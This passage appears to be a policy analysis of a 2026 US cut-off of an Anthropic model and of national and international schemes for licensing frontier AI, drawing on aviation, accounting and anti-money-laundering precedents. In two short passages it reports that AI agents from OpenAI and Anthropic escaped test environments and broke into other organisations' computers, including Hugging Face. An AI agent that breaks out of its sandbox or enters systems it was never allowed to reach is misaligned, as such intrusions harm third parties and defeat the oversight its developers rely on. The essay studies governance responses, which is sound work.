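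However, the test covered only what was in Amazon's report. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. In July, British and American government testers found that even K3 was far behind the leading American models at the hardest hacking task they set. A bypass that unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do would have given foreign users an ability they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic says nobody had found such a bypass by the end of June. The US government may have known more than it disclosed, but it has not published evidence of a more serious bypass.

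### How allies reacted

The French AI and Digital Council published its response, *Dependence Day?* (2026), within three days. It argues that an American "kill switch" is no longer hypothetical and that Europe should secure computing power for its own developers, attract engineers from abroad and build up its own frontier research. RUSI, a British defence think tank, worries in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that decisions about who may use the best models are moving out of open politics.

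Allied governments were more guarded. When Axios asked in August about early access to American models under the new testing framework, the EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond. Both have reason to be careful because their security agencies want that access.

The French council's proposals are recommendations, not budgets, and the last of them would be very expensive. OpenAI's research and training compute alone costs roughly $25 billion a year. Suppose a European government could build a comparable model for $25 billion a year and expected to lose access to American models in one year out of ten. As insurance alone, the project would be worth the cost only if each cut-off did at least $250 billion of damage. An interruption like the one in June would do far less damage than that, though a long one during a war or a trade dispute might do that much. A European developer would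 also earn revenue and train skilled people, so insurance is not the only reason to fund one.

Keeping an open-weight model in reserve is far cheaper. A few dozen chips can run K3, and neither the American nor the Chinese government can take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. Allies may therefore be most likely to reduce their dependence on the United States by relying partly on Chinese models, an outcome the Commerce Department presumably did not want.

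### How much control the cut-off demonstrated

The cut-off shows how much power one government already has. A single department took a leading model away from the whole world in one evening, without a vote in Congress or a court order. The department could do this because Anthropic runs the model on computers that Anthropic controls or rents, can close any customer's account, and has too much business in the United States to risk prosecution. OpenAI and Google are in the same position. The method would fail against Moonshot, which is outside American jurisdiction, and against any model whose weights are already public.

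The cut-off may also have made other companies more cooperative. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, although it presented this as part of its continuing work with the government. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". If the threat of another shutdown is enough, the government can influence releases without the political damage of ordering one.

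The controls had significant drawbacks, and the government lifted them after 18 days in return for a better filter and promises that largely extended Anthropic's existing cooperation. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The controls were also an awkward way to exclude foreigners because they excluded Americans too. To restrict only foreigners, developers would have to check the citizenship or residence status of hundreds of millions of users.

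Each use of the power also gives foreign customers a reason to look for another supplier. The earlier example of an agreement among ten states gives a rough idea of how much unreliability they might tolerate. Access to the monopoly's models was worth 4 to each member, an outside model was worth 1, and members stayed if the difference was at least 2.5. If members lose access for a fraction x of the time and use the outside model meanwhile, the condition becomes:

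3(1 − x) ≥ 2.5

They would leave if they expected to lose access for more than a sixth of the time, or about two months a year. A cut-off of 18 days every year would reduce the difference only from 3 to 2.85. But governments care about more than their average access. A defence ministry would worry most about losing access during a crisis, when its interests might conflict with Washington's, so it could want an alternative even if cut-offs were rare.

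### The unpublished testing framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials discussed it with selected companies on 4 August, while uninvited companies learned nothing of its contents. During the 30-day review, the developer has to limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. The National Security Agency led the group that designed the framework, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

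In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain because UK AISI helped test Fable 5 before its release, and a rule against sharing could end such cooperation. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework. The administration was still refusing to release any in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

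Many observers think the United States now has a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order made approval compulsory from the start, despite its wording. The Center for American Progress reasons that no single step created a licence, but that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner wrote both that article and the Lawfare one, so they count as one opinion. The agreement between the Foundation, which leans right, and the Center, which leans left, is more significant.

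Officials can answer that OpenAI waited only twelve days for permission to launch GPT-5.6 widely. They can also say that the order is voluntary, but a developer that ignores a request now has to expect a letter like the one Anthropic received, so its choice is not really voluntary. The system lacks the published criteria and the right of appeal that make an ordinary licence predictable. The newsletter Transformer made this complaint the day after the shutdown, calling the result "the worst version" of licensing because officials had acted arbitrarily and only after the model was on sale. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

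For now, the arrangement depends on an untested reading of export law. If a court ruled that access to a model is not an export, the government would lose its quickest way to punish a developer that refused, unless Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law.

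## Whether separate national licences could become one

The United States, the European Union and China each have their own system for controlling frontier models. The systems differ in what brings a model under control, who makes decisions about it and what the government can then do. A single licensing regime would have to replace these systems or join them together.

### What each government controls now

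The EU's AI Act lets developers sell a model in Europe without a licence. If training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, though, the Act presumes it poses a "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test for serious dangers, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At third-quarter rates of revenue, 3% would be about $1.2 billion for OpenAI and $2.0 billion for Anthropic.

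Training compute is an imperfect trigger for the stricter rules. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is more than six times over the threshold, while Kimi K2.5 is about 40% below it despite scoring almost the same on Epoch AI's index. The Commission can designate individual models below the threshold for the stricter rules, but it has to identify them first, and there will be more to identify as algorithms improve.

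The first big case may depend on what developers do before they release a model. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Commission asked both companies for more information in October, and it could open formal investigations in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the escapes.

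China's system is closer to an ordinary licence. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the mainland public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to register it with the Cyberspace Administration. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Companies test their own models against an official standard, which requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Many of the forbidden questions are political. Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026) notes that generated content must reflect "socialist core values". The regulator can suspend a service or have a foreign one blocked, but the rules don't cover research or services offered only abroad.

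A draft Chinese list of export controls from October 2026 would fill part of that gap. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes 23 AI technologies whose export would need permission. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites and apps, which the American letter to Anthropic cut off. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would need a simplified licence. If the final list keeps this licence requirement, the Chinese government would have a say in each future release of the most capable open weights.

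| | What triggers it | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Selling a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Restrictions on sale, fines |
| Chinese registration | Offering a service to the mainland public | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension, blocking |
| Chinese draft export list | Sending listed technology abroad | Commerce ministry | Refusal of a licence |
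| United States since June 2026 | A developer's voluntary request, or a letter from the Commerce Department | Security agencies, Commerce Secretary | Delay, export ban, prosecution |

These systems would be hard to merge even if the governments were friendly, because they test for different things. A Chinese registration is poor evidence that a model can't help with a cyberattack. The classified American test measures hacking, so a European regulator would learn nothing from it about loss of control.

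### Who would hold the power to block a release

Between June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis) each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that all three would exempt smaller models but want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and one body to set standards, certify developers and restrict access to models it considers too dangerous.

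AI developers disagree about how much of this power Washington should hold. Amodei goes furthest, proposing a federal agency that could block a release. At a G7 lunch in June, Altman proposed an international forum that would set testing standards and analyse risks. This would be a good way to inform a decision, but the proposal leaves open who would make it. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, joined by Anthropic, has argued in Europe for safety standards that companies write as their practices develop, under government oversight. Anthropic's position there is compatible with Amodei's proposal if companies write the tests and an agency enforces the results, though the companies would then decide much of what the tests can catch.

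Members of Congress had already proposed several regulators. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill to create an office in the Commerce Department that could stop the deployment of dangerous frontier models. It expired within weeks, when that Congress ended. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers who deployed an advanced model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. That minimum would be about 1% of OpenAI's revenue, so a developer in a hurry might decide to pay. A Californian bill would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models and given some legal protection to developers who obtained a certificate. It stalled in committee in 2025.

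A private certifier can attract more expertise than a government department because it can pay higher salaries. But its customers are the developers, who will prefer a certifier that passes their models. The same problem helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–08, when credit rating agencies competed for the business of the banks whose securities they were rating. Amodei's agency would not need the developers' business, but it would answer to a president who might favour some developers over others.

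#### Why the companies want American leadership

The three chief executives all want the United States in charge, rather than separate state rules or rival national ones. Having to satisfy only one regulator would save their companies a lot of work, and they would naturally choose the one they can lobby most easily. The June cut-off gave them another reason by showing that a foreign regulator's approval was of little use without Washington's consent. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that common standards would help to ensure "continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*.

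Allies could reasonably want the same thing, because Washington would find it harder to withdraw a model on a few hours' notice if the model had passed an agreed test. But none of the plans would bind the American government in this way unless it signed an agreement.

### Who has signed and who has stayed away

China made the first bid for a new organisation in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted it again that November at a summit of Pacific countries in South Korea. The proposal emphasises shared development and help for poorer countries. The organisation would coordinate rules, but governments that joined would not have to submit their models for approval.

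Amodei and Hassabis proposed the American version on 17 June 2026, five days after the cut-off, at a closed lunch with President Trump and other leaders during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains. They called for a coalition led by the United States, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted it to cover access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead, but no one made any commitments at the lunch.

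In July all members of the United Nations met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls it the first dedicated meeting of its kind. Both superpowers were invited, but almost 200 governments can't easily agree on anything strict.

#### American opposition

By September the US government opposed creating any new organisations. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that a White House official set out this position before a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, and that Canada intended to argue for more attention to safety. The meeting ended on 2 September with a consensus statement. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), the ministers agreed on six subjects, from intellectual property to supply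 chains, and on principles for investing in research and adopting new technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had cut off Anthropic's models in June, co-hosted the meeting.

The US administration has used strong powers over AI at home while opposing any foreign body that might acquire such powers. These positions are consistent if it wants to keep decisions about AI in Washington. They also make it harder to imagine the US leading a common licence, because other governments would expect some say in return for following American rules.

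#### The September call

On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal for control of frontier models. The official list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names from 20 countries, including two from Finland, and the European Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The list was open to new signatures, and about 30 countries had signed by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

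| Signed at the launch | Missing at the launch |
|---|---|
| Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates | The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India, South Korea |

The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses a capability threshold. This is the most ambitious text that a large group of leaders has signed, yet it would give the institution no power to refuse a release. None of the signatories is home to a leading developer, so they also had few releases of their own to refuse. The Dutch signature matters most because ASML, which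 makes lithography machines, is Dutch, but the call doesn't mention chips.

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that the leaders organised the call partly by text message. Carney had accepted American leadership in June but was by then proposing a global "technology stability" body. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he heard Trump saying that only "beating China in the competition" mattered.

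A smaller group met in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China and Google did not sign. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Companies are to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" would let one country rely on another's tests, which could do more to bring about a common licence than a new organisation would.

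#### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have been holding separate talks with each other. After a summit in September, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither side gave details. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find this in any written statement from the talks.

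An incident channel is modest, but it may be the most useful thing either government has agreed to. If an AI agent attacks a Chinese bank, Beijing needs to learn quickly whether a person ordered the attack. The channel would also give officials practice at exchanging technical facts, which they would need before either side could trust the other's tests.

#### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to seek an AI agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham first presented the country as an honest broker in September. On 30 November he set out four aims for a "Manchester Compact" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants people to be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and intervene, developers to disclose risks and report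 incidents quickly, independent experts to be able to check them, and AI to be kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham also offered other countries the help of UK AISI, which is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami.

The Miami summit is on 14 and 15 December 2026, so it has no results yet. The host has already asked that no new institutions be created. Burnham's deadline is the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

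Britain is a weaker example for other countries than its testing institute makes it seem. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the powers that British regulators lack, including a legal right of access to models and a "power to stop". Burnham would be asking other countries for commitments that no British regulator could enforce at home. He might do better to pass a law first, so that other countries could see a workable one.

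Companies sign such promises more readily than governments do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles in December, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles are voluntary and grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

### How common rules spread without a world authority

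None of these efforts would create a body that licenses models for the whole world, and the plan Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 doesn't need one. Under it, an international organisation would set minimum standards and inspect how well each country regulates its own developers. It would certify the countries that passed, and they would then refuse to import goods made with uncertified countries' AI or to sell those countries advanced chips.

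Trade restrictions change the incentives in the earlier example of ten equal states, where each state's restraint cost it 3.5 and gave every state a benefit of 1. Suppose each member now refuses to trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses t for every member that shuts it out. If k states have already joined, an outsider gets k − tk by staying out and (k + 1) − 3.5 by joining. It joins if:

t × k ≥ 2.5

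With t at 0.4, no state wants to join a group of six, but if the group has seven members, an eighth state joins, and then the other two. Without sanctions the group stopped at four members, but here each new member makes staying out worse for the remaining states.

Refusing to trade with outsiders also hurts the members. If a member loses 0.4 for each outsider it stops trading with, the group needs eight members before others want to join. A large state changes the result more. The United States has most of the frontier models and a huge domestic market, so smaller countries could hardly threaten it with exclusion, while nearly all of them would fear losing trade with it. This is the best argument for American leadership, and it doesn't depend on what is convenient for the companies.

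The import ban would be hard to enforce because a customs officer can't tell whether the engineers who designed a pump used an uncertified model. Chips are much easier to withhold, so in practice the scheme would depend mainly on chip controls, which have familiar limits.

#### Aviation

Amodei takes aviation as a model, as do Trager and colleagues. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country can expect others to accept its airworthiness certificates if they meet common minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets these standards and audits the national regulators, but it doesn't certify aircraft or punish anyone.

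Countries with valuable markets impose the punishment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators and bars airlines from adding flights to the United States if their country's rating is poor. It downgraded India in January 2014. The Indian regulator hired more inspectors, and the FAA restored its rating in April 2015 without requiring India to give up its aviation industry or join an American organisation.

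A country can quickly stop accepting another's certificate. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The FAA, which had certified the plane, said it was safe to fly, but China grounded it on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the FAA itself on 13 March. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020 and European regulators did so in January 2021, but Chinese airlines didn't resume flying it until January 2023.

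That was good for safety, since a single world regulator might have left the planes flying for longer, but it was bad for anybody who wanted one certificate to settle the matter. AI regulators would probably do the same, accepting an American approval until something went wrong and then each making its own decision.

Aviation regulators also had decades to learn from accidents and agree on tests, such as those that measure whether a wing will hold. Nobody has a comparable test of whether an AI model will stay under control, and a country is unlikely to accept foreign results from a test it doesn't trust at home. Countries can be slow to accept even simple inspections from each other. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the American regulator did not accept those of every EU country until July 2019.

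#### Accounting

International accounting standards spread because investors wanted to compare companies. The International Accounting Standards Board, a private body in London, began work in 2001. The EU required its listed companies to use the board's standards from 2005, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require them for most of their listed companies. The United States kept its own standards, but since 2007 it has accepted foreign companies' accounts prepared under the board's. Investors therefore work with two sets of standards and have managed reasonably well.

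The board failed to stay independent during the financial crisis. In October 2008 European governments wanted to let banks avoid reporting some losses immediately, and threatened to rewrite the standard themselves. The board changed it within days, without its usual public consultation. A body that set AI standards could expect similar pressure the first time a test result might keep an important country's best model off the market.

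#### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force shows how far a small club can extend its rules. The G7 founded it in 1989, and it still has only about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its recommendations without a treaty obliging them to. The task force has countries review one another and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious weaknesses, which makes banks wary of doing business in listed countries. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimate that a listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

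The task force's record is worse with powerful members. A 2016 review gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying who really owns a company. Congress passed a law to address this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies. The task force has never put the United States on its grey list. Near-universal compliance on paper has also done little to stop money laundering, as authorities recover only a tiny share of laundered money.

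A G7 club for AI could follow the same route, starting with the countries that control chips and models and then pressing the rest to adopt its standards. That pressure would probably work well on a country like Kenya. The club would be least able to discipline the United States, which matters more to AI than to banking.

### The licence that the United States went around

The International Seabed Authority is the clearest example of a single licensing authority for the whole world. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which about 170 parties have accepted, minerals under the high seas are "the common heritage of mankind", and only the Authority may license companies to explore for them or mine them.

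The United States never joined, although governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994 largely to meet American objections. The country kept a 1980 law that lets it license its own companies to mine the seabed. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up such licences, including for areas outside any country's waters. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one. The firm already held exploration rights from the Authority, through contracts that Nauru and Tonga had sponsored, but the Authority had still not finished its rules for commercial mining after years of work.

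The company could wait for a licence that most of the world would recognise or get one faster from a licensor that most of the world did not accept. AI developers would face the same choice if an international authority took months to review a model and one government offered approval in 30 days. The Authority's members can still refuse to buy minerals mined under American licences, and countries could likewise refuse to allow the use of a model that only one government had approved. Refusal would be much less effective if the model's weights were published, because they could spread without passing through a port or finding a buyer.

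Concessions may not be enough to secure American membership. American negotiators got most of what they wanted in 1994, but the Senate still did not approve the treaty. A common AI licence that relied on American membership might have to take effect while the Senate was still deciding, much as the seabed regime did.

### Imposing one licence and sustaining it

The US government could fairly easily impose a licence on American models, because it has already done something close to that. American developers build most of the frontier models the rest of the world uses, so Washington could create a licence with worldwide effect by passing one domestic law. Allies would have little choice but to accept it. China would be outside the licence, and its developers could take customers from any model the licence delayed.

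Bringing China in would require an agreement between the American and Chinese governments, which have so far announced only a dialogue and an incident channel. The Chinese government is very unlikely to let an American-led agency decide when Moonshot may publish a model. It might agree to keep the two licences separate, with each country licensing its own developers and testing their models for the same short list of dangers. Both countries already have the means to do this, and neither wants AI to help terrorists make a virus.

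Once it existed, a single licence would be easier to sustain than a joint project. Members would keep their own companies, so they would give up less by joining and gain less by leaving. Developers would get used to the tests, and the larger ones might come to like them because they hold back smaller competitors. Governments could also detect an unlicensed model on public sale much more easily than a secret training run.

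If a shared licence failed, it would most likely fail gradually. Each government would be under pressure to approve its own companies' models quickly, and a regulator that had promised to accept foreign approvals would have to accept the hasty ones too. Political misuse could end the arrangement sooner. If Washington used the licence to punish a company it disliked, or to press an ally in a trade dispute, other governments would start approving models themselves, as aviation regulators did in 2019, and they might not return to accepting American approvals.

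### Whether shared minimum standards would be enough

Many advocates of one licence mainly want to stop anyone from releasing a very dangerous model. Whether they need a single authority for this depends on how easily a model can spread to other countries after one government approves it.

Suppose three authorities each have the same independent chance of recognising a dangerous model. If a developer needs approval from all three, it can release the model only if all three miss the danger. If one approval is enough to make the model available everywhere, as with published weights, the developer can release it if any one of them misses the danger.

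| Chance that an authority spots the danger | One authority decides for everyone | All three must approve | Any one approval is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% get out | 6% | 78% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.8% | 49% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.01% | 14% |

For models that stay on the developer's own computers, separate licences can therefore be safer than a single one, because each country can keep a model off its own market. Real authorities would share methods and make some of the same mistakes, so the second column of results is too optimistic. Extra vetoes also stop more harmless models. If each authority wrongly refused one in ten harmless models, independently of the others, three together would refuse 27%.

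People want a single licence for open-weight models, but a minimum standard would achieve most of the same benefit. Suppose two authorities spot 95% of dangerous models and a third spots only 50%. If developers could choose any of the three, 55% of dangerous models would be released somewhere. Improving the two better authorities to 99% would only reduce this to 51%, while improving the worst one to 80% would reduce it to 28%. A standard that raises the weakest regulator would therefore help more than any improvement by the strongest, and governments can agree on one without creating a new authority.

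Minimum standards would be less useful to people who want a licence so that developers can slow down. A developer that has passed the tests has no reason to wait, and its competitors will pass them soon afterwards. Only a rule that limited the pace of development in every leading country at once would help, and it would require the kind of verification that makes joint projects difficult.

The licences would also have to cover more than release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in their developers' tests, so a licence required only for sale would not have stopped them. The British committee's list of missing powers includes controls on training, companies' internal use of models, and containment. Governments may agree on these more easily than on release. For example, a rule that developers must keep their test agents off other people's networks protects foreigners without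 restricting which models any country may sell.

The hardest standard to agree on would be a test before developers publish a model's weights. American developers keep their best models closed, so the burden would fall mostly on Chinese developers. China's draft export list would give its government a legal way to apply such a test. But the commerce ministry says most AI technology would stay freely exportable, and Chinese developers have won much of their foreign business by giving their models away.
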